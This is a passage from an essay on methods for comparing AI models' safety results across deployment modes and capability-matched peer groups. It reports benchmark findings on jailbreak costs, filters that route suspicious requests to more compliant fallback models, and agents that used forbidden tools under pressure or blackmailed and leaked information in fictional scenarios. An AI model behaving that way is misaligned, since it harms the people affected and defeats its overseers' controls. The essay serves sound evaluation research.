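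Filters can also make a system less safe in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. For the previous pair, released in June, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same.

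Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was "slightly less aligned" than Mythos 5.1 alone, according to the system card as quoted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026). The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In those cases, the filter correctly identified a suspicious request and then passed it to a model more willing to help.

One of Anthropic's attack tests seems to show the same problem. Fable 5.1 passed 64% of the requests to a fallback, and all the successful attacks came from fallback responses, with none from the 2,826 responses Fable wrote itself. However, the classifiers send the most suspicious requests to the fallback, so Fable answered an easier set. The comparison with Mythos is better evidence because the underlying model is the same and only the safeguards differ. The fallback may still be worth having, since it limits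 how much the most capable model can help with cyberattacks.

The same safeguards also lower ability scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the cyber safeguards intervened. That explanation is stronger evidence than paddo's argument that the gap is real because each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is almost 3 points, so a gap of 5.1 could be chance. An evaluator who used Fable's score to measure what the weights can do would underestimate their ability.

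### Refusals by the interface and by the model

Evaluators have known for years that testing a model through an interface doesn't show where a refusal comes from. In February 2024, Haize Labs' *Introducing the Red-Teaming Resistance Leaderboard* reported that GPT-4 and Claude 2 resisted attacks much better than other models, but that outsiders couldn't tell whether this was due to the models themselves or to classifiers the developers had added.

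The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, treats refusals by the interface separately from refusals by the model. The index combines five evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four are adapted from public tests, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench. FORTRESS, from Scale Labs, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one, and OR-Bench measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound sensitive. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth evaluation to test whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

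The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids disputes about whether a model should have refused.

Artificial Analysis tests closed-weight models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It says this simulates how a motivated actor could use each model. This approach suits comparisons of how easily people can misuse models, because a malicious user of an open-weight model has no reason to add a classifier. It is less suited to comparing how well developers train their models to refuse, since some of the closed-weight models' refusals may come from classifiers rather than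 training.

If only refusals by the model counted, the open-weight models' scores would stay the same, because those models have no other refusals. A closed-weight model would lose its interface's refusals, but would no longer be penalised for harmless requests that the interface blocked. In this invented example, refusals have twice the weight of harmless answers.

| Invented result | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
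|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight model with its interface's filters | 90% | 90% | 90.0 |
| Same closed-weight model without the filters | 80% | 95% | 85.0 |
| Open-weight model | 85% | 93% | 87.7 |

Adding its filters moves the closed-weight model from behind to ahead. A less precise filter could instead lower the model's score by blocking many harmless requests.

Evaluators can't calculate the second row just by leaving out the interface's refusals. Suppose an interface's filter blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests before they reach the model, and the model refuses 30 of the other 40. The model's own refusal rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 30%, if it would have answered every blocked request, to 90%, if it would have refused them all. Its 75% refusal rate on the 40 requests it received isn't a reliable estimate, because those are the ones the filter missed. Evaluators can only find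 the model's own rate by sending it the blocked requests with the filter off, which usually requires the provider's help.

An evaluator without that help can still report the two kinds of refusal separately. Many interfaces return an error or a special code when a filter blocks a request, whereas a model usually explains its refusal in ordinary text. An evaluator who saves those responses can publish the range, from 30% to 90% in this example, next to the combined rate.

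### CAISI's two configurations

CAISI had that kind of help for its assessment of GLM-5.2, and it used different configurations for different tests.

| Test | Closed-weight models | Open-weight models | What the test compares | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | System-level safeguards off | No added filters | What the models can do | What the public can get from the closed-weight models |
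| Safeguards and resistance to hijacking | System-level safeguards on | No added filters | What a customer of one model and a self-hoster of the other would get | Which developer trained its model better |

Turning the filters off for ability tests makes sense, because otherwise a blocked task looks the same as one that was too hard. UK AISI and CAISI did the same in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. The models' own refusals remained active in the GLM-5.2 assessment, though, so a model that declined some hacking tasks could still look weaker than it is.

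CAISI used one test, ExploitBench, for both purposes. It measures how far a model gets in developing working attacks on flawed software. With the system-level safeguards off, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. CAISI then ran ten ExploitBench tasks on the publicly available configurations and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or was blocked. Directly counting refusals and blocks avoids the problem with AutoGLM 9B, which looked safe because it was incapable.

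CAISI ran its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of through Z.ai's interface, and it warns that results through the interface may differ. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 can use CAISI's results directly, but one that buys access from Z.ai can't assume they apply, because Z.ai may have its own filters.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, but these tests don't show how much of that gap came from filters. CAISI already had access to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters off. If the developers had agreed, CAISI could have run the biology questions on those versions too and separated the effect of the filters from the effect of training. Those results would be especially useful to a regulator deciding whether to require filters.

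CAISI ran a compressed, 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to users, and it followed Z.ai's recommended settings. To check for mistakes, it reproduced the results Z.ai had reported on a science test and a mathematics test. This is good evidence that compression hadn't damaged the model's abilities, but weaker evidence about refusals, which compression could change without affecting the model's mathematics.

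### The cost of defeating a whole system

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares closed-weight models with their safeguards in place. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, safeguards include refusal training, filters on prompts and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions with several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and measured the safeguards by estimating how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find one.

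| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably more than $14,000 |

The top two models on the leaderboard each cost at least 240 times as much to break as the cheapest. FAR.AI tested every model under identical conditions, so the gap can't come from attacking some harder than others. But the leaderboard doesn't show which layer caused the gap, and it can't rank the top two because $14,000 is only a lower limit for each.

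A cost is more useful than a violation rate when the concern is a determined attacker, who can keep trying until something works, while the violation rate is more useful for ordinary users, who usually ask once. A model could have a high cost on this leaderboard and still give many harmful answers, because a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests doesn't count as universal.

FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic because they are based on an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also deliberately left out some attacks, and says that withstanding the rest doesn't certify a model as secure.

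The same measure would overstate how well an open-weight model is protected, because users can remove its refusals without a jailbreak. These four models are therefore a good peer group for someone choosing among commercial services, but not for someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards. The standard applies the same requirements to every model, as an absolute standard would, but the requirements all come from defences that peer developers already use. A developer therefore can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. However, the standard won't require a defence that no developer has adopted, even if the risk justifies one.

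### Fixing the mode and running a control

An evaluator should begin with the mode that the people affected by the decision will use. For the hospital that runs a model on its own servers, that is the downloaded weights with whatever filters the hospital will add. Each peer should be evaluated in the mode those people would use if they chose it instead, even if the modes differ. If the hospital's alternative is a commercial service, for example, it should compare the model on its own servers with that service, even if only the service has filters. But if the evaluator wants to know which developer trains its models better, the modes have to match.

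The evaluator should then record the details that could change the result:

- *Version.* The name and date of the model, and the date of the test. A provider can replace the model behind an interface without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and showed that statistical methods can detect such changes. They also found that about ten well-chosen questions are enough for several of the benchmarks, so an evaluator could afford to repeat a short check every month.
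- *Host.* The company or person running the model, and whether the test used a developer interface, a consumer app or local weights.
- *Quantisation.* The number of bits used for each parameter, such as the 8-bit form that CAISI chose.
- *System prompt.* The exact text, or a statement that there was none. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, HELM ran SimpleSafetyTests without a system prompt. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.
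- *Filters.* Which ones were on, and whether a blocked request produced an error, a refusal or an answer from another model.

Other settings can matter too, including which tools an agent has and how many steps it can take. CAISI's July assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with an error of about one point, while the later joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. A difference in set-up might explain this, but neither assessment includes that explanation. The gap is small but could decide a close comparison.

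Finally, the evaluator should test at least one model in two modes, with the same prompts and scoring. Without this control, which Pal's study lacked, a developer can blame a bad result on the mode. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested chatbots on voting logistics and found that one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface. If it used the same questions on both interfaces, that is a good answer to the objection, and publishing the two error rates would let readers judge.

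Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 prompts to an open-weight model on a local machine and again through a hosting service. The model breaks the safety standard on 120 prompts locally and 70 through the service, for violation rates of 12% and 7%. Of the prompts that led to violations, 60 did so in both modes, 60 only locally and 10 only through the service. The 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

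In the earlier example, peers of similar size had a median violation rate of 7%, which put the limit at 10.5%. This model would be flagged on its local result but pass on its hosted one. If those peers were all tested through hosting services, the evaluator shouldn't use the local result to claim that the developer trained an unusually risky model. The evaluator can still use it to warn people who plan to run the model locally, as long as the warning says the result is for local deployment.

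The evaluator also shouldn't subtract 5 points from every other local result, because other hosts have different filters and other models may gain more or less from them. The control shows only how large the mode's effect can be. If that effect is about as large as the gap between a model and its peers, the evaluator needs to retest them all in one mode or report them in separate groups. Outsiders usually can't run a closed-weight model as bare weights, but they can at least compare its developer interface with its consumer app.

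## Grouping by capability

Even in the same deployment mode, one model may be far more capable than another. Capability matching therefore compares a model only with models whose capability scores lie within a stated distance of its own. Model size and training compute are rough substitutes for a capability score, which takes more work to build and depends on which ability tests it includes.

### A score from many tests

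Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, built a capability score from 12 public tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The method has four steps:

1. Put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per test.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out.
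3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights (one per test) that spreads the models out as much as possible.
4. Multiply each model's standardised results by the weights and add them up.

As a formula, for *b* tests:

capability score of model *i* = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>i1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>i2</sub> + … + w<sub>b</sub>z<sub>ib</sub>

Here z<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s standardised result on test *j*, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that test. If there are only two tests and models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, both weights are 1/√2. A model that is 1 standard deviation above average on one test and 0.5 above on the other then scores (1 + 0.5)/√2, or about 1.06.

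Among 26 chat models, this single number captured about 71% of the variation in test results. The table shows some of the scores.

| Model | Parameters | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 70 billion | 4.58 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 1.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 0.72 |
| Falcon 40B | 40 billion | 0.54 |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | −1.86 |

Falcon 40B is close in ability to Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are about a fifth of its size. Grouping these models by size, within a factor of two, would put Falcon with Llama-3 70B, which is far more capable. It would also make Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B close peers, although their scores are almost 3 points apart.

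These scores are meaningful only within one set of models and tests. If an evaluator adds several weak models to the table, the averages fall and every other model's score rises. A score of 1.10 in one study therefore can't be treated as equivalent to 1.10 in another.

### CAISI's item response model

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from research on school exams that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In CAISI's version, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

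p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Model i has ability θ<sub>i</sub>, and task j has difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. The chance is 73% if its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty, and 27% if it is 1 lower. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties only from which tasks each model solved, by finding the values that best fit those results.

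This method accounts for how hard each model's tasks were, so the models don't all have to take every task. CAISI could therefore estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a hacking test from a subset of the tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also argue for analysing benchmark results with explicit statistical models, partly because they estimate how difficult each question is.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The ratings below come from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. The last column applies the formula to a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time.

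| Model | Rating, with 95% margin of error | Chance of solving the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 82% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 19% |

The formula assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so it can describe a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at mathematics only by averaging the two.

### How the choice of tests changes the peers

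When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it fitted a separate statistical model for hacking tasks. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 in overall capability but to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether GLM-5.2 is unusually willing to help with cyberattacks should compare it with Opus 4.6, since that model could give an attacker about as much help. GPT-5.2 is the better match for assessing GLM-5.2 as a general-purpose assistant. These matches also go out of date as developers release new models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, and evaluators will need to find new matches for it.

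Some tests no longer separate the best models. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so an evaluator who used only GPQA would call them equally capable. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

A developer that chooses the ability tests can choose its model's peers. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, included private ones, and found that V4 Pro performed more like the older GPT-5. If older models tend to have weaker safeguards, a developer might even prefer the less flattering match when it reports on safety. The evaluator should choose tests of the abilities that matter for the harm in question, and should do so before looking at the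 safety results.

### Matching models and comparing residuals

After scoring each model, the evaluator sets the maximum difference allowed between peers' scores. With a limit of 100 points on CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's peers would include GPT-5.4 mini, which is 51 points away, but not Opus 4.6, which is 199 points away. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for its cost comparison after ruling out American models that performed significantly worse or cost much more per token.

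The limit shouldn't be narrower than the scores' margins of error. If the errors for V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are independent, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 54 points. The two could be equally capable or slightly more than 100 points apart, so a limit of 40 points would include or exclude GPT-5.4 mini mostly by chance.

Alternatively, the evaluator can keep all the models and adjust for capability using regression. This means fitting a line that predicts each model's violation rate from its capability score, then calculating the residual, which is the model's actual rate minus the predicted one. A positive residual means that the model breaks the safety standard more often than its ability would suggest. The seven models below are invented, and the line that fits them best is:

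expected violation rate = 16% + 2 percentage points × capability score

| Model (invented) | Capability score | Violation rate | Expected rate | Residual, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 9% | 10% | −1 |
| B | −2 | 14% | 12% | +2 |
| C | −1 | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| D | 0 | 12% | 16% | −4 |
| E | 1 | 23% | 18% | +5 |
| F | 2 | 18% | 20% | −2 |
| G | 3 | 22% | 22% | 0 |

Only two models have a higher violation rate than F, but F has the second-best residual. E looks bad by either measure. Whether E is flagged under the rule used earlier (more than 1.5 times the peers' median) depends on the matching distance. D and F are within 1 point of E, and their median is 15%, so the limit is 22.5% and E is flagged at 23%. Extending the distance to 2 points adds C and G, which raises the median to 16% and the limit to 24%, so E passes.

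Regression uses every model, which helps when there are few close matches. But it assumes that the same line describes weak and strong models, and a few very weak models can tilt the line enough to change the conclusion about a strong one. Matching avoids that assumption but leaves fewer peers.

Wang and colleagues used rank-based regression, which makes extreme scores less influential. They ranked the models on two safety measures and on capability, removed the part of each safety rank that capability predicted, and correlated the remainders. The correlation between resistance to jailbreaks and not completing harmful agent tasks was still +0.72. General ability, at least as their knowledge tests measure it, therefore doesn't explain why the same models do well on both. A more likely explanation is that both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests.

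### When safety scores mostly measure ability

Adjustment matters most when safety scores closely follow capability. To find out when they do, Ren and colleagues defined two measures:

capability correlation = Spearman correlation between capability scores and safety scores

compute correlation = Spearman correlation between training compute and safety scores

A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is +100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and around zero if they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that a higher score meant a safer model. They could find or estimate training compute for 21 of the 26 chat models.

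| Test | What a high score means | Capability correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral wrongs | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33% | 34% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
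| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% | −67% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ranking models by ETHICS therefore indicates their general ability about as well as ranking them by another ability test would. A developer could train a larger model, get a higher ETHICS score and announce progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

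They suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge usually correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave often don't. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. The scoring formula can affect the correlation as much as the subject of the test does. Wang and colleagues gave models records of agents' behaviour and asked whether each record was unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at +0.71 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only +0.16.

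### Why recent results point in different directions

More capable models tend to do better when acting safely is difficult. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on long computer tasks that could go wrong because the request was vague or malicious. In one task, a user asked for tickets to be booked with "the card we used last time", but several cards were on file, so a safe agent had to notice this and ask which one to use. Agents that were better at following instructions generally had higher safety rates. When users tried to manipulate the agents, Claude 4.5 Sonnet stayed safe in 95.8% of the runs that could be judged, compared with 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

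Capability matters much less when any model could take the unsafe action. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a task and two tools, each described as able to complete it. One was safe but kept returning errors, and the other was explicitly forbidden. The forbidden tool needed no input, so even a weak model could use it. The agents then received increasingly urgent messages telling them to finish. OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%, although both were among the most capable models of their time.

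Across the 12 models in that study, safety results had a correlation of about 0.10 with ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Sehwag and colleagues describe this as a correlation with misbehaviour in one place and with safety in another, so its direction is unclear, but it is close to zero either way. With only 12 models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.6.

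A third pattern appears in advice to people in danger. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 messages written as if by people whose options are limited by war, poverty or the law. Telling a stateless person to go to the police, for instance, could get them detained. An automated judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on how safe their advice was to follow. It separately scored whether they understood the situation, gave advice the person could act on, and were honest and suitably sympathetic.

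The four models with the lowest overall scores for those other qualities also gave the least safe advice, scoring about 2 for safety. But among the eight models with the highest overall scores (3.44 to 4.39), safety scores only ranged from 2.80 to 3.08. Claude Opus 4.8 gave much more practical advice than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly less safe advice. A straight line fitted to all 15 models would therefore overestimate the safety of the highest-scoring models, so matching would be more reliable here.

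Wang and colleagues found that the direction of the relationship between capability and safety can differ between two safety tests, even for the same models and the same capability score. One test measured how often models avoided blackmailing someone or leaking information in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios. The other measured how safely the models responded to 50 harmful requests under three published jailbreaks.

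| Safety measure | Correlation with capability, 21 models from 2024–25 | After adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 (41 models) |

In the original set, more capable models tended to blackmail or leak more often, possibly because a model has to notice its leverage over someone before it can use it. More capable models may be better at resisting jailbreaks, though, if that requires recognising a harmful request in disguise.

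Both correlations became more positive when Wang and colleagues added models, but the 95% intervals for the two changes include zero, so the shifts could be due to chance. The correlation for blackmail and leaks was +0.07 among the 19 added models with those results. The evidence that capable models behave worse is therefore weaker than it first seemed. Evaluators shouldn't apply a capability correction from an old set of models to new ones.

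### Developers still differ after adjustment

Models with similar capability scores can behave very differently. Three models in Wang and colleagues' larger set scored almost the same on the knowledge tests. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

Wang and colleagues measured how much of this variation lay between developers by adjusting the safety ranks for capability and comparing the seven developers with at least three models each. They used an effect size that is around 0 if developers don't differ and 1 if all the remaining variation lies between them. It was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Leaving out any one developer gave values between 0.27 and 0.39 for blackmail and leaks, and between 0.41 and 0.69 for jailbreaks, so the result doesn't depend on a single developer.

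These differences are large, but they don't prove that the developers' safety training caused them, because each company contributed only a few models and the knowledge tests don't measure skill at using tools. But LPS-Bench also suggests that the developer matters. When users tried to manipulate the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safe in 39.0% of judged runs and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 9.0%.

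The relation between capability and safety also differs within developers.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks | Capability and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |

These figures are imprecise because each company has only four to eight models. But they suggest that a single regression line for the whole market may describe few developers well. Anthropic's more capable models tended to be safer, while Mistral's more capable models tended to be less safe, so a line fitted to both companies would be nearly flat.

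Grouping by developer is useful for checking whether a new model is worse than its predecessors. It can't show whether the developer's models are safe enough, because a risky model looks normal when the others are equally risky. Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions, so a successor that did so in 80% would look like an improvement. An evaluator who includes models from several developers should limit how many come from each, or the developer with the most models will largely determine the median.

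### Same ability or same date

Grouping models by release date is the easiest alternative to grouping them by capability, and it accounts for some of the change in safety training over time. Nakao and Takemoto found that newer models were safer in their hospital robot test. But models released around the same time can differ widely in ability. On CAISI's ratings, GPT-5.5 has about 19 times GPT-5.4 mini's odds of solving a given task, although OpenAI released them within a few months of each other.

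DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how grouping by capability differs from grouping by age. When CAISI tested it in April 2026, its closest match in capability was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more capable and only about two months old. Suppose V4 Pro had a violation rate of 10%, GPT-5 had 12%, and the two newer models had 6%. V4 Pro would look slightly safer than its peers when grouped by capability, but clearly riskier when grouped by age.

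Peers released around the same date are fairer for judging a developer's effort. A company that reaches a level of ability eight months after its rivals has had eight months to learn from their safety methods, so matching what they did at the time isn't much of an achievement. Peers with similar abilities are more informative for finding out whether a new model makes dangerous help easier to get, because they show how well other companies protected those abilities. A buyer needs peers that are on sale now and capable enough for the work, whatever their exact age.

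Sometimes a peer is both recent and similar in capability. Leading developers often sell a smaller, cheaper version of their newest model, which may be close in capability to a rival's best model. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, belongs to a recent generation and has a rating similar to V4 Pro's.

### The case against adjusting for capability

The main objection to grouping by capability is that capability is itself a source of danger. A more capable model can give better instructions for an attack and carry out more of the steps itself. Ren and colleagues point out that capable models are less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if someone misuses them. Adjusting safety scores for capability can therefore remove part of the effect the analysis is supposed to measure, a problem statisticians call over-adjustment.

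Suppose a developer replaces C with G, two of the invented models above. The violation rate rises from 14% to 22%, but both models have a residual of zero because the line predicts more violations from more capable models. A report that gave only residuals would show no change, while users would get 80 more harmful replies per thousand prompts. G's harmful replies would probably also be more useful to an attacker. If 10% of C's harmful instructions worked and 60% of G's did, the number of working instructions per thousand prompts would rise from 14 to 132.

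Adjusting for capability can also obscure the real harm a weak model does to users. On a test like LPS-Bench, where weak models do badly, a small agent that deletes the wrong files may still have an excellent residual, because agents that weak usually do even worse.

The objection is right about decisions that depend on total harm, but adjustment is still useful for other purposes. An evaluator can separately report how safe a model is for its ability and how much harm is possible. A laboratory testing a new method of safety training can use the residual to avoid mistaking an effect of greater ability for an effect of the training. A regulator deciding whether to allow G onto the market should instead look at its unadjusted violation rate of 22%, alongside the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

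Matching is easier to defend than regression in this respect because it doesn't change the violation rates. A hospital that needs a certain level of ability can compare the models that reach it and choose the one with the lowest rate. All of these models still carry roughly the same danger from that level of ability. The hospital cannot decide from this comparison whether to use a model that capable at all.

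### Weak models that look safe

AgentHarm's score makes the opposite mistake of giving a model credit when it attempts harm but can't carry it out. Capability matching reduces this problem by comparing weak models with each other, but the scores can still be misleading.

Llama 3.1 8B's safety score depends heavily on how invalid outputs are counted. In the planted-instructions test that Wang and colleagues ran, it produced valid output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its resistance rate rises to 74%, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 71%, if every invalid output counts as safe, and falls to 12% if every one counts as a successful attack. More capable models tended to produce valid output more often, so counting failures as safe would favour weak models throughout the ranking.

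Excluding failed runs doesn't fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues excluded runs with technical failures, except those where the agent had already done something unsafe. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 runs, 45 of them safely, and crashes in the other 40, after an unsafe step in ten of them. Under this rule, its safety rate is 45 out of 70, or 64%, although it was safe in 75% of the runs it completed. The rule can make agents that crash often look less safe, and may have contributed to the positive link between capability and safety in LPS-Bench.

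A weak answer can also look safe because it contains so little. The four weakest models in HearsayBench scored higher on the safety of their advice than on whether the person could act on it. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that these models' answers often had less in them, and that a sparse, generic answer may avoid recommending anything dangerous.

Automated judges sometimes make the opposite mistake and rate incoherent answers as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models further on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. An evaluator who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the extra training had made the models dangerous rather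 than incoherent.

The best remedy is to count failures separately, as Tang and colleagues did for phone agents, and to read a sample of them. The evaluator should also give each model harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If a model fails most of those too, its low rate of completing harmful tasks is very weak evidence that it would refuse them.

### Scores that combine safety and capability

Some leaderboards combine safety and capability into a single score. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) ranks models by how close they come to a perfect score on both, which favours balanced models more than a simple average would. But a model with 90% for capability and 50% for safety ranks the same as one with the reverse, and someone worried about misuse would view the two very differently.

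A combined score can also rise when safety falls. If Iranmanesh and colleagues had averaged each model's overall score with its safety score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have scored 3.20 and Claude Opus 4.8 3.43. Opus would have looked like the better choice for vulnerable people, although its advice was slightly less safe to follow. The researchers instead reported safety separately from the overall score, so readers can see that Opus's improvement was in other qualities.

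## One results table under different peer groups

An evaluator can see how much the choice of peers matters by regrouping the models in one published table. Wang and colleagues list AgentHarm safety scores and GPQA accuracy for 18 models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these comparisons are no guide to what to buy in December 2026, but the table is complete and anyone can check every calculation.

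Wang and colleagues ran each model once on 44 harmful tasks, with GPT-4o-mini, itself one of the 18 models, as the grader. A safety score *s* is easy to convert back into the average share of a harmful task that the agent completed:

harmful-task score = 1 − *s*

Mistral-Large has a safety score of 0.24, so its harmful-task score is 0.76. A higher harmful-task score is worse, but a low one can come from failed attempts as well as refusals. As before, the rule flags any model whose harmful-task score is more than 1.5 times the median of the other models in its peer group.

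### The 18 models

The parameter counts are the totals that developers publish.

| Model | Weights | Parameters | GPQA | Harmful-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | Open | 123 billion | 44.0% | 0.76 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Open | 141 billion | 33.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | Undisclosed | 40.2% | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Open | 12 billion | 28.0% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | 70 billion | 50.0% | 0.61 |
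| GPT-4.1-nano | Closed | Undisclosed | 50.3% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | Undisclosed | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Closed | Undisclosed | 65.0% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | Undisclosed | 66.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Open | 72 billion | 49.1% | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 671 billion | 59.1% | 0.39 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Closed | Undisclosed | 68.3% | 0.38 |
| Nova-Pro | Closed | Undisclosed | 46.9% | 0.25 |
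| Nova-Lite | Closed | Undisclosed | 42.0% | 0.24 |
| o3-mini | Closed | Undisclosed | 77.2% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Open | 70 billion | 46.7% | 0.22 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Closed | Undisclosed | 33.3% | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open | 8 billion | 30.4% | 0.11 |

The results table gives only the name "Mistral-Large", which could refer to either of two models. Mistral released the closed-weight Mistral Large in February 2024, then published the weights of its successor, Mistral Large 2, that July. The row above is based on a guess that Wang and colleagues tested the successor, which has 123 billion parameters. If they tested the earlier model, it belongs in the closed-weight group and its size is unknown.

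### Mistral-Large

Mistral-Large ties for the worst score in the table, yet it passes in one of these five groups.

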